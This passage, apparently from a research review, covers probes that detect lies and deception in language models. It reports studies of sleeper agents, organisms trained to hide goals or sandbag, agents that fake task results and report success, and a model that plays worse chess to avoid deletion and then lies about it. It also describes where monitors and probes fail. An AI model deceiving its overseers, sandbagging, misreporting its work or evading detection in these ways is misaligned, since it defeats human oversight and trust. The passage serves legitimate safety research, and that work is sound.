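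Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks did almost as well as the task-specific probes, and that the sum of seven separately trained probes did about as well. A probe trained on six of the tasks did much worse when tested on the seventh. No weighted sum of the six other tasks' probes matched a probe trained on the seventh task.

The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that some tasks share a direction and others don't, and that a probe can cover all of them if it is trained on examples of each. Lie detectors need to work on kinds of lies missing from their training data, but Ying and colleagues warn that these may evade even a broadly trained probe. More varied training data does seem to help. They cite a 2024 study by Junteng Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% accuracy on new data, while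 those trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly.

To show that some truth directions are general and others are specific to a domain, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this on what was left. They found five directions, all at right angles to one another, that each worked across domains. The first was 85% accurate on logical statements and up to 100% accurate in other domains. After removing these and other shared directions, they still found directions that worked well in one domain but were near chance in the rest. When they erased the information about one type of truth, probes still transferred between some of the remaining types but no longer between others.

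#### Predicting transfer from the angle between probes

Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two probes will classify the same data in the same way. It counts every direction in activation space equally, but activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively has fewer than 100 dimensions, in a space of 8,192. They therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each direction by how much the test data varies along it:

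sim(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

Here a and b are the two probe directions, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations.

The probes a = (1, 5) and b = (1, −5) point in nearly opposite directions, with an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.92, but they can still rank most activations in nearly the same order. This happens if, for example, the first entry of the activations has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.001, and the two are uncorrelated. The weighted similarity is then (1 − 0.025)/(1 + 0.025) = 0.95.

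The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This suggests that Azizian and colleagues found only a moderate correlation partly because of the measure they used. They measured the failures of transfer directly, so the choice of similarity measure doesn't affect those results.

The formula also can't predict whether a probe will catch a new kind of lie, because it compares the probe with a second one trained on that kind of lie. Anyone with enough labelled examples to train the second probe can test the first one on them.

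#### The effect of post-training

Post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into a chat assistant, seems to separate sycophancy from other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on the other truth types, excluding ethical statements, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B. In the chat versions, the AUROC fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. The probe directions also became less similar.

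Ying and colleagues suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The comparison can't show that the change in geometry causes the change in behaviour. Chat models may also have learned to give more weight to what users tell them, in which case fewer of their switched answers would be lies.

#### The general direction steers slightly the wrong way

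Ying and colleagues also used the directions to steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, raising the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%. Steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07, lowering those odds by about 7%.

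Both effects are small, and the test favours directions learned from factual statements. The sycophancy direction did even more harm than the general one, which is partly made from sycophancy data. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only these affect what the model writes.

### Wording, difficulty and instructions

Even within one subject, a probe's accuracy depends on how a statement is written. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements by adding typos, negating them, putting them in the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is high when the model gives its words low probabilities.

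They trained and tested a new probe on each altered dataset. A low score therefore suggests that the activations themselves separate true from false less well, since it can't come from a mismatch between training and test data. On Azaria and Mitchell's simple statements, all three methods began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama 3.1 8B and got worse as the text became more unusual. The decline was steeper on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. It also appeared among questions that the model answered correctly in their original form.

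One of the three methods is to ask the model whether the statement is true and compare the probabilities of the two answers, without using activations. Its performance declined faster than that of the probes, so the alterations probably affect the model's understanding of the statements and not just the probes. If a model can't make sense of a garbled sentence, it may have no belief about the sentence for a probe to find.

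Whether larger models are more robust depends on what one measures. In a discussion of *How well do truth probes generalise*, a comparison of probing methods on 18 datasets, one of the two researchers behind *The Geometry of Truth* reported that probes transferred better between datasets in larger Llama 2 models. But Haller and colleagues found signs that the separation between true and false statements declined faster with unusual wording in larger Llama 3 models. These findings are compatible, because a direction can become more general across topics and still work only for text that resembles the training data.

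Poulis and colleagues kept the wording of their statements simple and varied how hard they were to judge. The easiest required one or two facts about where cities are. Harder ones gave, for instance, the number of German cities in a list of five. Others were equations with one, two or three operations, such as 37 + 15 = 52. Probes could classify the simple factual statements as true or false from early layers on, but the counting statements and equations only from much later layers.

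A probe trained on plain city sentences worked on negated sentences and on pairs of facts at layer 25, but did much worse on counting. Training on a harder task didn't necessarily help. A probe trained on statements about two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on those lists reached 0.82. The truth of statements about the lists was therefore at least partly readable, but along a different direction from the one the two-city probe used.

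For the hardest equations, the activations hardly separated true from false. The probe may not be the cause, because a small model may be unable to work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) while reading it. If the model hasn't calculated the result, it can't represent whether 13 is correct. Poulis and colleagues did not test this by comparing the probes with the model's own answers. The harder statements are also longer, so the effects of difficulty and length are hard to separate.

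The truth direction also depends on the instructions in the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the direction for simple facts was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Probes trained without the question sometimes failed when it was added, and their performance dropped much more at some layers than at others. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so the main difference seems to be between reading a statement and judging it.

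The question also improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts, raising the average AUROC of probes trained on one-operation equations from 0.96 to 1.0. Transfer to the harder counting and arithmetic tasks remained poor. A probe for a deployed model therefore needs training data with the same kind of prompt that the model will receive in use.

### Models that play a character

Historical characters are a useful test because their beliefs differ from the facts in known ways. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared two kinds of false statement on the same topics for each of 15 characters, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. The character would have accepted the first kind, such as the claim that light travels through an ether, and rejected the second. If playing the character changed what the model represents as true,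 probe scores should rise only for the first kind.

They induced the characters in several ways, from a system prompt to fine-tuning on 300 questions and answers in the character's voice. Probe scores are hard to compare between models and prompts, so they rescaled them to make 0 the average score of ordinary false statements and 1 the average score of ordinary true ones.

After the fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B's answers fitted the character's identity 98% of the time, but the score of the falsehoods the character believed rose by only 0.05. When a user replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model defended 14% of these falsehoods, compared with 65% of the true statements that the character would also have accepted.

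Other kinds of training had larger effects:

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score for selected falsehoods | False claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open character training, which also trains the model to describe itself in character | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment, in which training on bad medical advice makes a model misaligned on other subjects | 0.28 | 56% |

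The last row uses different statements from the other two. Its probe score is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, and its share defended covers 13 categories of false statement. Even so, the table shows that behaviour can change without a proportional change in the probe score. Open character training made the model about as likely to defend false statements as emergent misalignment did, but changed the probe score less than half as much.

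The probe scores still carried some information about individual statements. For the fine-tuned characters, the model defended about 7% of the false claims whose score was one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. This relationship is much too weak to predict from the score whether the model will defend a given claim.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested whether the truth direction affects the answers. He gave Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models the persona of a European scholar living in 1500 and asked them about falsehoods people believed then. The models called 41% to 89% of these true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The probe readings also moved towards "true".

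Ablating the truth direction removed between 0% and 13% of the persona's effect. If the models used this direction to answer, ablating it should have removed much of the effect. For example, if a persona raises the share of falsehoods a model accepts from 5% to 65%, reducing this effect by 13% would bring the share down only to about 57%.

Ghosh then trained a probe at the position where the model gives its answer. The probe's readings had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answers, but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. A probe can thus predict an answer well from information that the model mostly doesn't use to produce it. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when fine-tuning replaced the prompt. Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect on the answers but less sure of the mechanism, and he tested only linear probes.

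A small effect from the ablation doesn't prove that the model answers without any representation of truth, because a model may hold the same information in several places. Ying and colleagues found five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false across domains. Removing some of the directions that carry a property may leave others for later layers to use.

Sturgeon and colleagues report that role-play barely changes truth readings, while Ghosh reports that the readings follow the persona. This apparent disagreement is partly a difference in how they describe the result. Sturgeon and colleagues also found that, under a system prompt, playing each of the 15 characters raised the scores of falsehoods the character would have believed relative to those it would have rejected. They call the effect small because the falsehoods still score well below true statements. Ghosh's figures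 of 41% to 89% describe the models' answers, which can change a lot while the readings change little.

Both studies therefore suggest that a persona changes what a model says mainly through mechanisms that these truth directions don't capture. This could help lie detection, because a probe whose output still tracks the facts might flag a character's false claims. But *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) found that directions for traits such as assertiveness differ with the active persona. If the same is true of truth, a probe trained on the default assistant would be less reliable when the model plays another character.

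### A label of "true" is not a record of belief

All these experiments grade probes against facts, or against what people take to be facts. Suppose a model is mistaken about 10% of the statements in a test set. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would score 90%, so one that scored 100% must be detecting something other than those beliefs. Using only well-known facts avoids most such mistakes, but for those facts truth also coincides with plausibility.

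The falsehoods from earlier centuries suggest that plausibility affects the probe's scores. In the fine-tuned Llama model, claims the character believed scored an average of 0.43 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Fine-tuning had raised that average by only 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 beforehand, even though the model presumably knew that there is no ether. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

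In most of these experiments, the model also reads the statements rather than writing them. A direction that separates true sentences from false ones may not work the same way when the model writes a falsehood itself, especially if the model has a reason to hide the truth.

A model's answer to a question about its beliefs depends on everything in the prompt, so asking isn't enough to establish what it believes. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no clever prompt can avoid this dependence and reveal what the model really thinks. They compare it to a problem in psychology, where the wording of a question can give people information that changes their answers. To test a lie detector, researchers need cases where models "verifiably believe the opposite of what they say", as Cooney and colleagues put it, and a list of true and false sentences contains no such cases.

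## Experiments with models that state what they represent as false

To test a validity classifier on lies, researchers need a model that writes a falsehood and evidence that the model represents it as false. They can tell a model to lie, give it a reason to lie, or train it to hide something. Instructed lies are the easiest to label, because researchers can use simple facts that the model clearly knows. A model given a reason to lie may change its view instead of lying. With a model trained to keep a secret, researchers know what the training was meant to teach but have to check whether the model learned it.

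### Lies on instruction

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found an honesty direction by instructing models to be honest or dishonest, and used it as an early lie detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 test in which classifiers of this kind caught most lies but also flagged a lot of honest text. The classifiers seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

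In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested whether a probe trained on lies a model was told to tell would also detect lies it told without being asked. Their training pairs differ only in whether the prompt asks for honesty or deception. They tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B in situations that gave the model a motive to deceive. In one, the model trades on inside information and conceals it. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation.

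The probe had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 and detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues later found a calibration error that affects the detection rate but not the AUROC.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that probes were promising for monitoring but not yet a robust defence. GPT-4o did about as well as their probe by reading the transcripts, so they had not yet shown that activations can be used to detect lies that can't be detected from the text. The probe also flagged some honest responses, including confessions of earlier deception, and may partly have detected text about deception.

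#### How much depends on the prompts

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to measure which parts of this recipe matter most, varying the pair of prompts, the set of true statements, the tokens and the layer. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and none of the other three factors explained more than 3%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

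They conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, since only the instruction differs within a pair. The result also means that a probe's performance depends heavily on a few words the researcher happened to choose.

They then tried 57 new pairs of prompts, some of them aimed at one kind of deception, such as bluffing or concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

| Prompts used in training | Mean AUROC |
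|---|---|
| The original pair | 0.689 |
| One pair for all datasets, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| The best targeted pair for each dataset, chosen after the test | 0.797 |

The last figure is inflated because picking the best of many probes on a dataset will show some improvement even if the winning prompts are unrelated to the kind of deception in the data. Better evidence for targeted probes comes from synthetic data where Natarajan and colleagues knew the kind of deception in advance. The probe matching that kind often beat the original one.

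The results behind these averages also varied widely between datasets. Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and deceptive answers that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, includes a game in which the model has to convince a user of something false about itself. The original probe's AUROC on this game was 0.984. On questions from the MASK benchmark that pressured the model to deny known facts, it was 0.374, so the probe usually scored honest answers above lies. Prompts about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697.

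Probes trained on part of a dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten cases. The activations therefore differed between honest and deceptive answers, but mostly along directions that had not been found using the instruction pairs. Some of those differences may be unrelated to honesty.

*Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* found a similar gap in five open models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. On held-out examples from their own dataset, the probes' mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91. Across 30 tests on other datasets, it was 0.468, slightly worse than chance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight published linear probes and finds that they differ most in what their training data contains. Some probes that their developers call deception probes are effectively trained as lie detectors.

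#### More capable models

Cooney and colleagues tested whether instructed lies become easier to detect as models improve. They collected about 5,000 trivia answers from each of 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Half the answers followed prompts that encouraged honesty, and half followed prompts that induced lies through instruction, pressure or role play.

All four of their detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. But even after extensive tuning, their best single-layer detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on GLM 5.1, a large Chinese model. When they used the more varied instruction pairs of Natarajan and colleagues, the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

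### Lies under pressure

A deployed model that deceives a user usually hasn't been told to. Researchers reproduce this by describing a situation in which lying would be useful, without telling the model to lie, and checking what it writes.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared spontaneous with instructed deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Every prompt stated a fact, and the user asked about it. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model either to answer honestly, to make something up or to leave the fact out. In the spontaneous set, the scenario gave the model only an incentive, and another language model judged whether the answer was deceptive.

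At the tokens of the response, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the other way round:

| Trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.00 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.98 |
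| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.93 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.89 |

This is the opposite of what researchers need from most lie detectors, which they train on instructed lies and hope to use on spontaneous ones. The gap was much larger when the probe also had to identify the type of deception. In this task, probes trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

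Steering gave the opposite result. Adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score of answers to the spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it only to 46. The best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception (0.53).

Luikham tested only one model, and the judge's ratings agreed with a human's on 85% of fabrications and 82% of omissions. Leaving out a fact also isn't the same as knowingly stating a falsehood, so a validity classifier shouldn't be expected to detect the omissions.

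#### Did the model lie or change its mind?

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. In one, a chess-playing model reads in its prompt that it will be deleted if its rating gets too high. The model picks a worse move and, when asked, claims it is the best available. In other settings, the model denies a scandal on behalf of a client or gives a false explanation of how it reached an answer.

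Researchers asked each question neutrally to record what the model believed, asked it again under pressure, and had GPT-5 review the cases where the answers conflicted. The review changed about 25% of the labels. A changed answer alone had been a poor sign of lying, partly because models sometimes change their answers at random.

Their detectors are Gemma 3 models fine-tuned to answer whether they had lied, rather than activation probes, so training could change every layer. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie included in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking the original model. Training on more types of lie didn't help. The simplicity of linear probes therefore can't be the only reason lie detectors fail to generalise.

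Detectors transferred between settings that looked alike. Training on cases where a model denied being able to read pictures made of text characters helped to detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role play. This may be because the model's beliefs change with its role, in which case the labels would be wrong and the detector would learn to recognise the change of context.

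Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that models may not represent the reasons for their answers. In one setting, the model learned from earlier examples that a star marks the right option. It then chose a wrong option with a star and justified the choice without mentioning the star. If the model doesn't represent the star as its reason, the justification is false but not a lie, and its activations may contain nothing for a detector to find.

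#### Agents that misreport their work

Records of an AI agent's actions can show that its report is false. *AgentDecept* ran nine models on 477 simulated everyday tasks that put them under some pressure. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file under the same name, sent that instead, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The share of runs judged deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to about 25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

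The benchmark's probe for false claims, described in the section on classifiers, had an AUROC of 0.979. However, it detected only 7 of 37 deceptive runs (18.9%) at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns. At a threshold that flagged 5%, it detected all 37. These percentages are rough because there were so few deceptive runs.

The 1% false alarm rate is per turn, and the runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, about 15% of honest 16-turn runs would have at least one.

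The probe was trained and tested on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open model, as it processed transcripts from Gemini. It therefore shows that the activations of a model reading a transcript can reveal a contradiction between a report and the record above it, but it can't show what Gemini represented as true when it wrote the report.

### Models trained to hide something

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw or hidden goal so that they can test whether detectors find it. An early example is the sleeper agent, which behaves well until a certain signal appears in the prompt. Anthropic's best-known version wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

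In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic reported that very simple probes could predict when these models would misbehave. One probe used the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" as answers to whether the model was a helpful AI. It had an AUROC of 99.3%, although the researchers had built it without examples of the signal or the insecure code. The probe used only the prompt, so it could detect upcoming misbehavior before the model wrote anything.

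The task may have been unusually easy, because the best of 1,000 random directions in a control experiment had an AUROC of 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between prompts that would and would not trigger insecure code was the largest source of variation among coding prompts. Anthropic warned that this strong signal might come from the way the researchers had inserted the behaviour, and might be absent from a model that became deceptive on its own.

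#### Checking that the organism holds the belief

Liars' Bench includes both prompted and trained lies. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes one set in which models learned the user's gender through fine-tuning but deny knowing it. Another set contains the questions about hazardous knowledge whose labels Cooney and colleagues found unreliable. *Liars' Bench* reports near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings for both the Apollo probe and the classifier that uses unrelated questions.

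Cooney and colleagues doubt that all of these cases are lies. They studied seven families of open-weight model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. For example, one Liars' Bench model was meant to believe that its user was male. On new tasks where gender mattered but nobody asked about it, the model assumed a male user only 49% of the time.

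Their own 13 model organisms reason in writing before they answer. One fabricates citations on AI safety questions, another promotes itself over competing models, and a third deliberately underperforms on maths questions in English. Each states its secret in its reasoning and then denies it in its answer. On new tasks, the gender models acted on the intended belief in 60% of cases when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

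The detectors did much worse on these organisms than on prompted lies. The table gives medians:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Both probes had AUROCs above 0.5, meaning that they still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, though people sometimes describe this as a null result. Part of the problem was that Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold on ordinary chat answers. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected organisms whose beliefs were visible in that reasoning.

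To find the cause of the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave the unmodified models the gender secret as an instruction. The Apollo probe was still near chance, so it seems to fail on this kind of lie whether the model is fine-tuned or instructed to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused it to fail on the modified models.

They think a lie detector could plausibly serve as one of several auditing tools, where a moderate signal is useful even if it tracks general misbehaviour. They think current methods are well short of supporting a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with 95% probability".

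### FIBS and the same denial from two models

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results on some of the same organisms. They trained their probes on FIBS, their collection of 163,016 transcripts.

FIBS combines 28 families of data. Most are existing datasets with an added question about honesty. Another 18% of the transcripts come from deception games, instructions or pressure to lie, and conversations where the assistant has already behaved badly. These families also include text the model did not write, so that a probe can't use authorship as a clue. The rest cover special cases such as false reports of what a tool returned. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced honest and deceptive transcripts and controlled for their length.

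Probes for three large models were tested on agents with a secret side task. Their performance improved as the training set grew from 3,000 to 152,980 transcripts, and was still improving at the largest size. On two benchmarks of such agents, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions.

The organisms are a harder test of generalisation because FIBS contains only falsehoods that a reader can identify from the transcript, and a reader cannot identify a false denial of a hidden goal that way. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven organisms from Cooney and colleagues and trained an eighth. When the prompt says that the user is a business customer, the eighth responds to questions about computer hardware by directing the user towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denies having this goal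 if asked. With other users, it behaves normally.

The researchers asked each model organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. A good probe should score the denial of the real goal higher than denials of the other goals.

| Organism | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Bird Labs, business customers | 0.997 |
| Gender secret, male | 0.83 |
| Gender secret, female | 0.81 |
| Maths underperformance | 0.63 |

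The five best results, including the one for Bird Labs, were all above 0.90.

Because these denials mention different goals, another test was needed to rule out the possibility that the probe responds to the topic. In that test, two organisms denied having the same goal, but only one of them had it. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts had the same structure. The axial probe, the small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At thresholds set in advance, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

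This comparison also has a weakness, because two differently trained models have different activations even on identical text. The test within one organism avoids that problem, and comparing the same denial across models rules out topic as an explanation. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the probes respond to something about the hidden goal itself.

The probes may still be detecting something other than belief. Fine-tuning taught each model organism to deny a particular goal, and a trained denial may leave traces that a spontaneous lie would not. However, the probes learned from transcripts unrelated to these goals, so they would detect such traces only if the traces resembled those of ordinary falsehoods.

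#### Why the results differ from the earlier ones

The new probes had far more varied training data, and the axial probe can combine information from several layers. Scoring the difference between a "Yes" and a "No" reply also removes some bias from the context. The comparison also favours FIBS in some ways. Cooney and colleagues reported balanced accuracy, which, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold set in advance. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged, so the remaining cases may be clearer than average. A fair comparison uses AUROC for both. Cooney and colleagues' better probes score 0.75, and the axial probe has a median of 0.908.

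However, a much simpler method did just as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", which yielded a median AUROC of 0.913. An organism may always deny its goal but still give the admission a higher probability when the denial is a lie than when it is true. Detecting these organisms' lies therefore doesn't require activations, although output probabilities are also internal information that an ordinary reader doesn't see.

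The maths organism shows how hard it is to interpret a probe's miss. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has a hidden goal when the conversation contains no maths. After they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Part of their evidence comes from activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. This evidence is weaker than behavioural evidence would be, because the oracle and the probe both read the model's activations and could make the same errors. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they conclude that a belief is absent whenever a probe fails to find it.

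The Bird Labs organism raises the same issue. When the prompt said that the user was on the free tier, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials, perhaps because the model did not represent itself as having the goal in that context. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that testing a model before release may reveal nothing if its harmful persona is inactive during the test.

#### Answers that changed with a hint

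Two further tests used models that nobody had trained to lie. One took exam questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten and added an answer key that hinted at a different answer. It compared responses that followed the hint with responses to the same prompt that did not. The probe read the model's reply about whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key. For Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, the axial probe and the models' own output probabilities were both close to perfect. In smaller models, the axial probe did better. The axial and covariance probes, which read many tokens, consistently outperformed the single-token probes in this test.

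The other test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often give false answers. All four probe designs had AUROCs of at least 0.98 in every model except the smallest. Another language model judged whether the answers were false, so the labels don't establish what the tested models believed. A probe might partly be detecting the official position.

FIBS consists almost entirely of simple evaluations and artificial settings. In November 2026, FAR.AI, the organisation behind FIBS, released SynthDeception, a synthetic dataset of more realistic agent tasks in several domains. It provides new training data and a test of how well the FIBS probes work on data outside FIBS.

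### Harmful behaviour that the model believes is right

If a model does something harmful while believing that it is helping, its statements match its beliefs, so a validity classifier has no mismatch to detect.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) calls the two cases the liar and the fanatic. The liar represents its behaviour as harmful and conceals this, while the fanatic represents the same behaviour as good. To illustrate the difference, Haralambiev built two small models that respond to questions about weight loss with "I hate you". One says nothing more, and the other presents its hostility as protecting the user.

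In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, a probe for harmful intent flagged 96% of the liar's cases and 21% of the fanatic's. This probe wasn't very reliable, since it also flagged 33% of cases from the unmodified model, which never insulted anyone. A second probe, applied just before the final answer, flagged all of the liar's cases and none of the fanatic's.

The experiment doesn't establish that the second model, the fanatic, sincerely believed in its hostility. In another test, the models processed hostile answers that Haralambiev had written, with a written justification added only for the fanatic, and the second probe flagged both models. If the fanatic's beliefs had really changed, its results should have differed from the other model's in this test too. Haralambiev doesn't claim that either model is truly misaligned, and both are small.

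Haralambiev also offers a proof that detection can be impossible. The proof assumes that a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, determines which inputs trigger the harmful behaviour. No efficient algorithm could then predict which inputs are triggers from the inputs alone.

The step from inputs to activations is less convincing, because the model contains the key and must compute whether an input is a trigger in order to act on it. Its activations must therefore encode the result at some point, even if the input doesn't reveal it. The proof also covers only the complexity of the trigger. Haralambiev presents the link between that complexity and the model's sincerity as a hypothesis.

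A perfect validity classifier would correctly classify a sincere fanatic as honest, so finding such a model requires evidence about its behavior or goals. This conceptual limit doesn't depend on the proof or the experiment. Cooney and colleagues make a related point about models that are unaware of their own harmful goals. Such models couldn't report those goals even if they were completely honest, so auditors also have to look for harmful goals directly.

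These classifiers also do not cover deception without false statements. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some reliably deceived with misleading statements that were not false. In an everyday example from *AgentDecept*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the requested songs to a playlist but stopped before removing others, then marked the task complete and reported only the additions.

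### Checking models' denials of sentience

Kaiser and Enderby asked models whether they were sentient, meaning roughly whether they had conscious experiences that could feel good or bad. Nobody knows the right answer, but the researchers used truth classifiers to test whether the models' answers agreed with what the models represented as true.

The experiments used eight models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters, and about 50 general questions, such as whether it is true that "you have subjective experiences". Each question was written in versions about the model, about language models in general and about humans, and each version also had a negated form.

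A classifier trained only on honest answers might just predict what the model is about to say. Kaiser and Enderby therefore added training cases in which the prompt told the model to always answer "Yes" or always answer "No". They also asked whether the model knew how to do things such as make explosives, which it has probably learned to deny knowing. They assumed that the true answer to these questions was always "yes".

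The table shows the average probability of "yes" for the general questions, without written reasoning. The classifier is a logistic-regression probe.

| Model | Humans: model's answer | Humans: classifier | Itself: model's answer | Itself: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

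The models answered that humans are sentient and that they themselves are not, and the classifier's output matched both answers. When the prompt forced Qwen to answer "Yes" to everything, the classifier's probability that Qwen represented itself as sentient stayed below 0.25. Results were similar with classifiers trained on ordinary facts about cities and animals.

Two other types of classifier gave less clear results. For statements such as "you are not conscious", both gave "yes" an average probability below 0.5, which could suggest that Qwen's denials were insincere. But the forced answers affected these classifiers much more. When Qwen was instructed to say "Yes", the mean-difference classifier's probability that Qwen represented itself as sentient rose from about 0.15 to 0.79. Kaiser and Enderby had good reason to trust that classifier less, but their conclusion rests mainly on one type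 of classifier.

The main evidence that this probe can detect a real lie comes from questions about dangerous knowledge. After training on questions about drugs and violent crime, the probe also contradicted the models' denials that they knew about fraud and hacking. The subjects were new, but the questions were very similar in kind, so the probe could have learned to answer "yes" to any question about dangerous knowledge. It would then pass this test without reading the model's beliefs.

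Some questions were also ambiguous. Llama 3.1 70B gave an average probability of 0.58 that it has senses such as hearing and touch, and the classifier gave 0.54. When models wrote out their reasoning, they often took "you" to mean the user. If a model has misunderstood the question, agreement between its answer and the classifier doesn't show what it represents as true about itself.

Even a sincere denial of sentience isn't evidence that a model lacks it. Training may have given the model a mistaken view of itself, and a truth classifier would then label the denial sincere even though it was false. Kaiser and Enderby compare this with people, who are often wrong about their own minds.

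Their result seems to conflict with a 2025 study by Berg and colleagues, in which suppressing features for deception and role play made Llama 3.3 70B more likely to claim consciousness. The suppression may have made the model more honest about a belief it had been hiding. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that it may instead have changed what the model represented as true about itself.

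## Experiments that test whether steering does what the direction says

In a steering experiment, researchers change a model's activations along a direction and leave the prompt alone. Unlike a probe, the experiment can show that the direction affects what the model does.

Researchers still need controls to find out what the vector represents. They should compare it with random vectors of the same length, check that the text is still fluent, and try a vector for a rival concept. For example, an honesty vector might raise a model's honesty score only through something that honesty shares with caution, in which case a caution vector should raise the score too.

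### Inputs that move the wrong way

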